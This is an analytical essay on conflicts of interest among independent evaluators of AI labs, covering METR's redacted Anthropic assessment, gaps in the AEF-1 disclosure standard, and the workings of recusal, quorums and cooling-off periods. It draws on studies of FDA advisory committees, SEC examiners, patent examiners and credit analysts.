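Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the Forum's letter would allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains how the company used this right. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

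METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relies on it, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Heavy redaction makes conflicts of interest matter more because readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment about evidence they can't see.

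One of those evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman reports this, linking to METR's own disclosures for the assessment, and points out that the answer to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was accurate, but only because the question doesn't cover job talks.

The team was so small that one person could matter a lot, and the evaluator did about 40% of the work if they worked full time throughout. Job talks also make the temptation described by Brezis and Weiss more concrete. An evaluator who has already discussed a role knows which managers will decide, and perhaps what the job would pay, while one who only hopes to join some lab one day has to guess how a harsh finding would affect their chances.

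This was surely a conflict under METR's outsider test, and METR's policy calls for mitigating conflicts where possible. METR could remove the evaluator from the team, keep them away from the conclusions, have a colleague redo their analysis, or ask them to suspend the talks until publication. These measures offer very different levels of protection. Readers can't judge how much the tie mattered without knowing what the evaluator worked on, when the talks started and what METR did about them, and Bak-Coleman's account of the case includes none of these details.

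Some evidence suggests that METR was not simply lenient. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to NPR, the assessment itself worried people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. An evaluator trying only to please its host would probably have written something less provocative. But a report can be critical overall and still be too gentle on one point, so this doesn't settle whether the job talks had any effect.

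### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's first article mapped the links between evaluators, donors and labs, and people involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. In his second article, published on 3 December 2026, he writes that AEF-1 doesn't engage with the large existing literature on conflicts of interest and that almost all of its 39 references are specific to AI. The medical journal editors' policy, by comparison, is about a page long.

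Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who used to work for the lab and gave his shares in it to his sister. The evaluator's organisation gets funding from a charity whose founder invested in the lab. During the evaluation, the lab offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

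Read against the clauses he quotes, the standard seems to treat the main kinds of tie as follows:

| Tie | Specific AEF-1 provision | General duty to disclose potential conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recently left the lab | None; the question covers only current jobs | Probably applies |
| Past consulting for the lab | None, for the same reason | Probably applies if the work was related |
| Job talks or a pending offer | None, for the same reason | Clearly applies |
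| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Must disclose the stake; no express ban on control by a competitor | Applies |
| A sister owns shares in the lab | None, according to Bak-Coleman | Probably applies if the evaluator knows |
| A donor owns shares in the lab | None, according to Bak-Coleman | Unclear |

His criticism of the checklist is right, but he slightly overstates it when he writes that someone with a pending offer would "still be considered independent". The employment question is part of the disclosure clause, and someone who answers "No" still has a general duty to disclose. METR, for example, disclosed the job talks even though the specific question didn't cover them.

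Relying on the general duty would still be unwise, because it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, including which **past jobs** to disclose. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which then credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its *Frontier Risk Report*, an assessment of OpenAI and other labs. Bak-Coleman's source for the move dates from September 2025, about five months before the assessment began, and he found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Cunningham may have done only technical work of the kind Brundage and colleagues would allow, but even under their proposals, readers should be able to learn of his tie to OpenAI.

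The same gap applies to consulting. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. Past advice on a different risk is a fairly weak tie, and there is no sign that it affected the report. If he had assessed the system card, he would have been reviewing his own work.

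AEF-1 could fix this with a small change in wording. The scientific journal PNAS considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add discussions about jobs to the same question. Many evaluators would then have to answer "Yes", but that answer wouldn't exclude them from anything.

**Competitor stakes** are a more serious omission, because they concern AEF-1's conditions and not only its disclosures. Clause 2.2 doesn't prevent a lab from having financial control over the organisation that evaluates its competitor, so OpenAI could control Anthropic's evaluator. The employment question does cover direct competitors, so the Forum evidently saw that they matter. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes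 a product that competes with the one under discussion. The panellist may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

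Goodfire also has a reason to favour OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A takeover offer resembles a job offer to a whole organisation. Even after refusing, the owners know they have a potential buyer and roughly what it would pay. This could make Goodfire too gentle on OpenAI, while its other tie could make it too harsh, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

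How much this conflict matters depends on how people use Goodfire's findings. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI is free to take advice from whomever it likes, but the conflict becomes a public concern if OpenAI presents Goodfire's published findings as an independent check on its safety.

**Relatives and friends** are harder to write rules for. AEF-1's general duty could cover a sister's shares, though an evaluator might not know about them, and it is even less clear how the duty applies to friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that accountants'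 standards would probably force it to recuse itself. Gyges writes that accountants generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

That comparison is persuasive as a reason to keep particular people off an audit. If an employee's partner works at Anthropic, METR could send someone else to audit Anthropic. The comparison is less persuasive as a reason to disqualify all of METR, unless most of the staff have such ties or the conflicted person runs the organisation. An outsider can't tell whether either is true from a general disclosure that "some staff" have strong ties. AEF-1 could name the ties that matter most, such as those to partners, close relatives and housemates, and require evaluators to report how many people on the team have them.

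Finally, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets **donors** hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Clause 2.2 wouldn't normally cover a donor who owns a small part of a lab, because it concerns control by the lab itself. METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't cover outside investors either.

An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it can ask before taking their money. Any disclosure requirement would need a threshold, since a large foundation may hold a trivial stake in a lab through an investment fund. A sensible rule might require only donors who provide a substantial share of the evaluator's income to declare any direct holding in a lab it assesses. Some donors would refuse, which could be expensive for an organisation that doesn't charge labs for its work.

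## Can a small panel recuse conflicted members and still reach sound decisions?

Recusal works only if enough members are left to do the audit. The seven-member panel in the earlier example can spare only two members. How often it would lose more than two depends on how common conflicts are and whether several members share the same ties.

### How often could seven members act?

Suppose each member has a 30% chance of a conflict with any given lab, and one member's conflicts tell you nothing about another's. A panel of *n* members with a quorum of *q* (the minimum number who must take part) can then act with probability

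*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *c*<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = *q* to *k* = *n*

Here *c* is the chance that a member has a conflict, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With seven members and a quorum of five, the panel can act if at least five members have no conflict. The chances that exactly five, six or seven members have no conflict are 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, which add up to about 65%. If conflicts with the four labs are also independent of each other, the chance that the panel can audit all four is 0.647<sup>4</sup>, or about 18%.

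With ten members and the same quorum, the figures rise to about 95% and 82%, because the panel can lose five members instead of two. Some of that gain comes from letting half the panel decide. If the authority required a majority of six to take part, the figures would be 85% and 52%.

The 30% is invented, but it is close to the rate on the drug committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of these committees from 2001 to 2004. Members and temporary voters disclosed at least one financial conflict in 28% of their appearances, with rates ranging from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. A seven-member panel could audit a given lab 97% of the time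 at the 10% rate, but only 21% of the time at the 51% rate. An authority should therefore find out how many ties its likely candidates have before it sets the panel's size.

A quorum also doesn't ensure that the members present have the right skills. Lurie and colleagues mention that there was no cardiologist at a meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. If an AI panel has only one specialist in monitoring AI agents, the same 30% risk means a 76% chance that at least one of the four audits will lack that specialist. With two such specialists, the chance that at least one audit will have neither is 31%.

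### Shared employers and donors

The calculation assumes that members acquire conflicts separately, but in a field as small as AI evaluation, they often won't. If three members work for the same institute and an investor in Lab C starts funding it, all three acquire the same conflict at once.

If three members always share the same conflicts and each member's individual risk stays at 30%, the seven-member panel can still act about 64% of the time, almost the same as before. But the ten-member panel drops from 95% to 89%, so it fails more than twice as often. If every member has the same ties, the panel can act 70% of the time whether it has seven members or a hundred, so adding members helps only if their ties differ from those of existing members.

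Conflicts on the FDA's committees did cluster. At 14% of the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, at least three-quarters of the committee's members had a conflict. If conflicts had been independent, a committee of nine, the median size, would have reached that level at about 0.3% of meetings. One reason for the clustering is that some topics involve more companies than others. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* describes a more extreme case from outside the FDA. On a 12-member panel on chronic lung disease, three drug companies each had ties to 11 members, including the chair.

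Ties can also cluster across labs, since someone with a tie to one lab is more likely to have a tie to another. If the same members had conflicts with all four labs, the panel could audit all four 65% of the time and none of them 35% of the time. The 18% figure for auditing all four is therefore probably too low.

### What should a recused member miss?

The narrowest kind of recusal covers only the vote. The FDA has sometimes let a member with a conflict join the discussion but not vote. On the seven-member panel, the former employee of Lab A could explain how the lab keeps its records and then abstain.

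Recusing conflicted members only from the vote suits a committee that answers yes or no better than one that writes a report. Most of an audit finding takes shape before any vote, when someone decides which problems to mention and whether to call them "significant" or "critical". In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents gave slanted estimates that they apparently believed, so a conflicted member who is recused only from the vote could still sincerely argue for softer wording.

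If a panel member who owns shares in Lab B reads Lab A's unreleased test results, they learn something that could affect their investment, even if they never speak. Keeping them away from the evidence is therefore more urgent than keeping them out of the discussion. The reverse is true for a former employee of Lab A, who has already seen much of the evidence and is more likely to sway their colleagues.

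A fully recused member may still be able to address the panel as a public speaker. Lurie and colleagues describe an FDA committee member who stood aside because he had invented a competing product, then spoke in the public part of the same meeting, where he disclosed his conflict. Public speakers with conflicts may deserve more attention than they get. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of the FDA's committees and found that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times higher for public speakers with financial conflicts than for those without. An AI panel's rules should specify whether a recused member may submit evidence and, if so, how.

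The scope of recusal also affects what the quorum means. If the authority counts everyone who joins the discussion toward the quorum, a seven-member panel with three conflicted members still has seven people "taking part", although only four may vote. The authority can avoid this mismatch by counting only the members who may vote.

### Does a tie to a competitor count?

If only direct ties matter, the seven-member panel keeps enough members for every audit. The former employee misses the audit of Lab A, and the shareholder misses the audit of Lab B. Even if the authority also recuses the institute employee from the audit of Lab C, every audit has at least six members.

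But if a tie to any competitor disqualifies a member, the former employee and the shareholder miss all four audits. That leaves only the five people each audit needs, so a single illness would stop the work. If the institute employee's tie counts too, only four remain and the panel can't audit any lab.

The general calculation supports the same concern. A member with a 30% chance of a conflict with each of four labs has only a 24% chance of having no conflicts. Under the strict rule, a seven-member panel could act about 1% of the time and a ten-member panel about 7%. A panel would need well over 30 members to be able to act 95% of the time.

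A small panel therefore has to distinguish between competitor ties. Owning shares in a competitor is a good reason for recusal, because their value can rise or fall with the finding. Having worked at a competitor three years ago is a much weaker reason.

### Who decides?

The FDA itself decides whether a conflict of interest disqualifies a member of its advisory committees. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how the process worked until 2007. Agency staff listed the companies and products that a meeting could affect, and each member reported any interests in them on a form. Other staff decided whether an interest was a conflict and whether the committee needed that person anyway. Ethics staff reviewed any proposed exception, and a senior official approved or refused it. A member could also choose to stand aside.

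A panel that audits AI labs could copy most of this. It is important that neither the lab nor the other members decide who is recused. A lab with that power could remove a strict reviewer by finding a tie to complain about, and panel members might be reluctant to exclude a colleague they have to keep working with.

This system depends on neutral officials. In July 2026, an FDA panel considered whether to allow wider use of several peptides, unapproved drugs favoured by the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel was due to include experts who promote the drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler,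 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Recusal can remove a member with a conflict, but it does little if the people who choose the panel pick members for their views.

### Alternates, larger rosters, non-voting experts and waivers

**Alternates** are reserve members who sit when regular members can't. Two alternates, each with the same 30% risk of a conflict, would give the seven-member panel nine people to draw on. The FDA relies heavily on a similar arrangement. GAO found that 42% of the 1,218 participants in 83 meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA had appointed for a single meeting to add expertise or make up a quorum.

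In the study by Lurie and colleagues, temporary voters had conflicts almost as often as standing members, 27% of the time compared with 29%. Alternates from the same small field add numbers without adding much independence. The authority should also fix the order in which it calls on alternates. Otherwise, whoever chooses the alternate could pick one likely to agree with them.

**A larger roster** works in much the same way, except that everyone on it is a full member. More people then need security clearance and training. Different members also hear different audits, so two labs with the same weakness might get different grades.

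**Non-voting experts** supply knowledge but do not count towards the quorum. The former employee of Lab A could answer the panel's written questions about the lab's systems without seeing the draft. On FDA committees, industry representatives can join the discussion but can't vote. When Lurie and colleagues did their study, guest experts invited by the FDA did not have to declare their conflicts, and the researchers wanted the agency to require it. An AI panel should require declarations from anyone who gives it advice.

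**Waivers** allow a member to take part despite a conflict. One of the FDA's tests for granting them is whether the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. If the authority allowed one waiver per audit, the seven-member panel would need only four members without conflicts, and could act 87% of the time.

Lowering the quorum to four would have the same effect on those odds, without giving anyone with a conflict a vote. A majority is three votes whether four or five people are voting. A waiver therefore makes sense when the panel needs a particular person's knowledge, but not when it only needs a fifth member.

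| Arrangement, with a 30% chance of conflict per member and lab | Can audit a given lab | Can audit all four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members, five needed | 65% | 18% |
| Seven members, five needed, one waiver allowed | 87% | 58% |
| Seven members, four needed | 87% | 58% |
| Seven members and two alternates, five needed | 90% | 66% |
| Ten members, six needed | 85% | 52% |
| Ten members, five needed | 95% | 82% |
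| Seven members, five needed, any competitor tie disqualifies | 1% | 1% |
| Ten members, five needed, any competitor tie disqualifies | 7% | 7% |

### How FDA committee members with conflicts voted

All of this assumes that keeping conflicted members out is worthwhile. The FDA's committees are a good place to check that assumption, because their members vote in public and their conflicts are on record.

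The agency rarely used recusal in the years that Lurie and colleagues studied. At least one member or temporary voter had a conflict at 73% of meetings, but committee members recused themselves in only 1% of appearances (22 cases). The transcripts include a reason for four of these recusals.

The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific products and compared the votes of members with and without conflicts on the same committee. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval, 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60% of members without conflicts supported a drug, about 66% of members with conflicts would support it.

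The pattern behind this average is odd, because members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, which would normally be against the competitor's interest. For ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, the ratio was 0.74. But that figure came from only 11 meetings, and its confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is compatible with anything from strong bias against the sponsor to considerable bias in its favour. The researchers suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

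Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The result would not have changed at any of the 76 meetings. The margin would have become less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because taking four people out of a unanimous vote in favour shrinks the margin even if all four were impartial.

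*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up study for the FDA, supports that caution. It added medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, and extended the data to early 2008, for a total of 172 meetings. With unanimous votes excluded, removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18. Differences in the likelihood of voting for a product were no longer statistically significant for any type of conflict, although a separate simulation still found more support than expected from members with ties to competitors.

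In this larger sample, removing everyone with a conflict would have changed the result at seven of the 139 meetings where anyone had one. Six of the changes would have made or broken a tie. The other would have reversed a 2007 vote on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine. The committee had voted 9–6 that the vaccine's benefits would outweigh its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. The changes did not consistently favour or harm the companies.

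A 2005 committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors had a more worrying result. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside both studies' samples. It is a single case that probably drew attention because it was so striking, but it shows that averages over many meetings can hide an occasional vote in which conflicts matter a great deal.

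These studies are significantly limited as evidence for AI panels because they leave out members whose conflicts were serious enough for the FDA to exclude them. They measure only the effect of ties the agency considered tolerable, so they can't show that excluding the other members was unnecessary.

The FDA's committees are also larger, with about 12 members at an average product meeting. If every other member voted by coin toss, one member's vote would decide the result 38% of the time on a panel of five, compared with 23% on a committee of 13. Real votes are much less evenly balanced, but a biased vote is still more likely to change the result on a small panel.

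### Ties to one company or to several

The early studies grouped members who had worked only for the sponsor with those who had also worked for its competitors. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated the two groups, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011.

Members with interests only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. For members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant. The odds were highest for members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, at 4.97 times those of members with no ties.

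If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, these odds ratios would imply a chance of about 60% for a member with interests only in the sponsor, 54% for one with interests on both sides, and 83% for one who served only on the sponsor's advisory board.

Counting ties may be a poor way to judge a reviewer's independence. A consultant who has advised all four labs may depend less on any one of them than a consultant who has advised only Lab A. The first consultant would declare more ties but might be the safer choice for an audit of Lab A.

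The evidence for that is not very strong, though. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily arise by chance. The advisory board result is harder to dismiss, but companies may invite people onto their boards because those people already like the product. In that case, the tie wouldn't have caused their opinion. Excluding such a person could still be sensible, since they would have made up their mind before the panel saw the evidence.

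This also may not hold for AI. Ties to several drug companies may cancel out when one drug's success is another's loss. But if a panel accepts a weak kind of safety test, all four labs benefit, so someone with ties to all of them would have no reason to be strict.

### Does strict exclusion cost expertise?

*Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) describes a "shared pool" dilemma, in which government and industry want the same experts. If the best experts have the most ties to industry, a panel that excludes people with ties will be more independent but less able.

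The FDA hired consultants to compare the expertise of advisory committee members with and without conflict-of-interest waivers. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 members on years of experience, publications and citations. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, and those without averaged 0.31. For scale, a member who scored 0.42 had 296 publications and one who scored 0.32 had 140, though both had 24 years of experience.

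Members with conflicts tended to have stronger academic records, but it is less clear whether they were better judges of a drug. Publications are a rough measure of judgment, and a scientist whose research gets industry money may publish more because of it.

In the same study, expertise was essentially unrelated to the size of the financial interest among members with waivers, whose median interest was $14,500. This result is tentative because the data include only 46 waivers, but it suggests that a panel could exclude members with large interests without losing greater experts than it would by excluding members with small ones.

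The consultants then tried to find replacements for 17 members who had waivers at four meetings. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average score was 0.54, which is high partly because the consultants had looked for people who scored above 0.40. Thirty of the candidates had stated in publications that they had no conflicts, which in theory was enough to replace the members in every specialty except pharmacology.

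Ackerley and colleagues nevertheless called a conflict-free committee "speculative". They hadn't asked any of the candidates whether they would serve. They also had good reason to doubt the published statements, because the same search found disclosures for only 11 of the 17 members already known to have financial conflicts. Three of the 17 had declared in print that they had no conflicts.

FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups looked at the same data and told the FDA it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts. Their argument has some force, because the search took little more than an hour per candidate, and Lurie and colleagues had found that seven of the 16 drug committees already kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. GAO also thought the FDA could have looked harder, particularly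 among retired experts, university staff and statisticians. But GAO heard that people also refused to serve because of the time involved, the financial forms and the bad publicity that some meetings attracted, so a list of 70 qualified candidates doesn't show that enough of them would agree to join a committee.

Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007. It barred members from meetings that could affect their own or their close family's finances, unless they received a waiver because their expertise was essential, and it capped the number of waivers. In 2008, FDA guidance made anyone with more than $50,000 at stake ineligible for a waiver.

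Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed suggest that conflicts among committee members became less common after the law.

The best evidence that conflict-of-interest rules can weaken a panel comes from Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. They found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 law and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. They also found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' expertise and other characteristics than on their financial ties. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the quality of the drugs that reached the committees. Still, a less expert panel might well miss problems that a more expert one would catch, and an AI panel that excluded everyone with inside experience would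 run the same risk.

In the earlier report *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) argued that conflicted members were also more often right, because they were about 40% less likely to disagree when the FDA went on to approve a drug. This is weaker evidence, because a member who votes for every drug will never disagree with an approval. The FDA also usually follows its committees' advice, so its decision is not an independent check on their votes.

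The people who study these conflicts have interests of their own. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The FDA paid for the reports by Ackerley and colleagues. The university centre that published Golec and Cooper's report accepts corporate funding and had a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer on the board that oversees such research. Each group's conclusions lean the way its ties would suggest, but Lurie shared his data with the FDA's consultants, who largely reproduced his results. The basic figures are therefore fairly trustworthy, even where the groups disagree about what to do.

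There is less evidence on vacancies. Golec and Cooper cite the head of the FDA's drug centre, who said in 2011 that the near-ban on conflicted members had made it hard to find people experienced in drug science to fill seats. Pham-Kanter notes that Congress later relaxed the rules. In September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide recruitment drive for its committees, but that doesn't show that conflict rules had made recruitment difficult. The effect of excluding conflicted experts also depends on where an agency can recruit. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for drug companies in the previous three years, but it can draw on scientists from many countries, while most AI evaluators work in two.

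Stricter rules can also miss ties that run through an organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations* that the FDA has paid less attention to members who represent patients and consumers, even though drug companies fund some of the groups they belong to. The institute employee on the AI panel has a similar tie, through an investor in Lab C. A rule that covered only members' own finances would miss this tie, yet exclude a scientist with a few thousand dollars in shares.

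How much expertise a panel loses by excluding conflicted members probably depends most on the specialty. In the search by Ackerley and colleagues, five of the seven candidates in biostatistics had stated that they had no conflicts, compared with only one of the seven in pharmacology. An AI panel would probably find a similar divide. Plenty of statisticians with no ties to a lab could see what was wrong with a survey of 16 employees, so the panel could insist on appointing one of them. Far fewer people outside the labs have run a monitoring system for AI agents. To get that expertise, the panel may have to choose between granting a conflicted expert a waiver, using one as a non-voting adviser, and appointing someone who is still learning the job.

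## Do cooling-off periods reduce the influence of past and future employers?

A panel has to decide how long a former lab employee must wait before auditing that lab (a recusal window) and how long a member who has audited a lab must wait before taking a job there (a post-service restriction). Several studies show that a past or future job can change how people judge an organisation, but far fewer test whether making people wait improves their judgment.

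### Past employers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the accounts of listed companies, and some of its examiners used to work for accounting firms. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that examiners' ties to their old firms weakened oversight of the companies those firms audited, and that the effect could last several years. The SEC restricts reviews of a former firm's clients only during an examiner's first year.

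The tie was indirect because the examiners were reviewing their old firm's clients, not the firm itself. An AI panel could have the same problem if a member used to work for an evaluator and a lab's safety case relied on that evaluator's tests.

The effect was weaker when examiners had done more work elsewhere between leaving the accounting firm and joining the SEC. A member who left Lab A two years ago and has since worked at a university may therefore be a safer choice than one who came straight from the lab. The McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* argues that the usual cooling-off periods of one or two years may be too short for professional loyalties to fade.

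Other evidence on past jobs is mixed. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found no systematic difference, across 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, between the results of SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of their colleagues. But the researcher Jared Heern said in the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) that utility commissioners who came from utility and fossil fuel companies tend to make more decisions that benefit the industry.

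The two SEC studies can both be right because the study of trial lawyers tested whether people from private practice were more lenient in general, while the study of examiners tested whether they were more lenient when their former firm was involved. If loyalty attaches mainly to a particular employer, a recusal window should stop the former employee of Lab A from auditing it for several years but need not stop them from auditing the other three labs.

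This is evidence that one year is too short for the tie to fade. It doesn't show that a longer cooling-off period would produce better reviews, since the agency might have to give the work to someone less able or leave it undone. In *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, Toynbee told Blumberg that a "magic cutoff" might be hard to apply at an agency with so few staff.

### Patent examiners and analysts who favoured future employers

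The most detailed evidence on the influence of future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may pay a new patent attorney as much as $160,000. A supervisor has to approve each decision, but this is mostly a formality.

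Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower estimate compares each examiner's decisions across firms and accounts for some firms having higher success rates with all examiners.

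An innocent explanation is possible. An examiner might see several excellent applications from a firm, grant them, and then want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann did several things to test for this:

- They compared years with strong and weak job growth. The gap averaged 16 percentage points in strong years and 7.4 in weak ones, which makes sense if examiners were courting firms that might hire them.
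- They looked at firms that never hired the examiner but were in the same postal district as the one that did. Examiners granted about five percentage points more of these firms' applications too.
- They checked where examiners had gone to university, since people often look for work near their old university. Examiners who later joined law firms granted more patents to firms near theirs, while examiners who stayed at the office did not.

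The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been worse, because later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. The office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random, so examiners couldn't have produced these results by picking easy cases from favoured firms.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think this can happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. The result for nearby firms is especially worrying for an AI panel, because a reviewer who hopes to work at some lab, but doesn't yet know which, might be lenient with all of them.

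Credit analysts show a similar but smaller bias. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for a company they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and those ratings became less informative about the companies' credit. There was no evidence that they inflated their ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), which they call modest.

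*The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that in the year before a company hired a stock analyst who covered it, the analyst's earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations all became more favourable to the company.

### Analysts and lawyers whose job prospects made them better or tougher

Two other studies found what Che's theory predicts, that people who hope to move into industry have a reason to show their skill.

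*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors) between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27% joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected their ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than similar colleagues were 78% more likely to join one of the banks.

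This could simply mean that banks hire talented people. To see whether the prospect of a bank job also made analysts work harder, Kempf compared each analyst's ratings when a move to a bank was more or less likely. One test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. The other used departures by analysts who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. In both, a rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

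But Kempf also found favouritism. Rating one bank's deals optimistically made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimistic ratings didn't improve job prospects in general. According to ProMarket, analysts' performance on their future employers' securities worsened only in their last year at Moody's.

deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 31% had left for private law firms. Where a case led to damages, these lawyers tended to win more than their colleagues did. The clearest results were for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from a typical law firm to one at the 75th percentile for SEC work went with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and the lawyers were 7.4% more likely to charge the company's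 chief executive.

Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so it would leave out any favour a lawyer did by dropping an investigation early.

*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) also found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and the private sector enforced more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who didn't. This might be because of what they learned in industry, or because industry hires more forceful people.

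### Why the studies disagree

These findings disagree less than they seem to, because ambition appears to make people better at the job in general but worse at judging the organisation they want to join. Kempf's analysts were more accurate overall but also had something to gain from pleasing a particular bank. The patent data show the same split. Patents from examiners who later joined law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for those that went to future or prospective employers.

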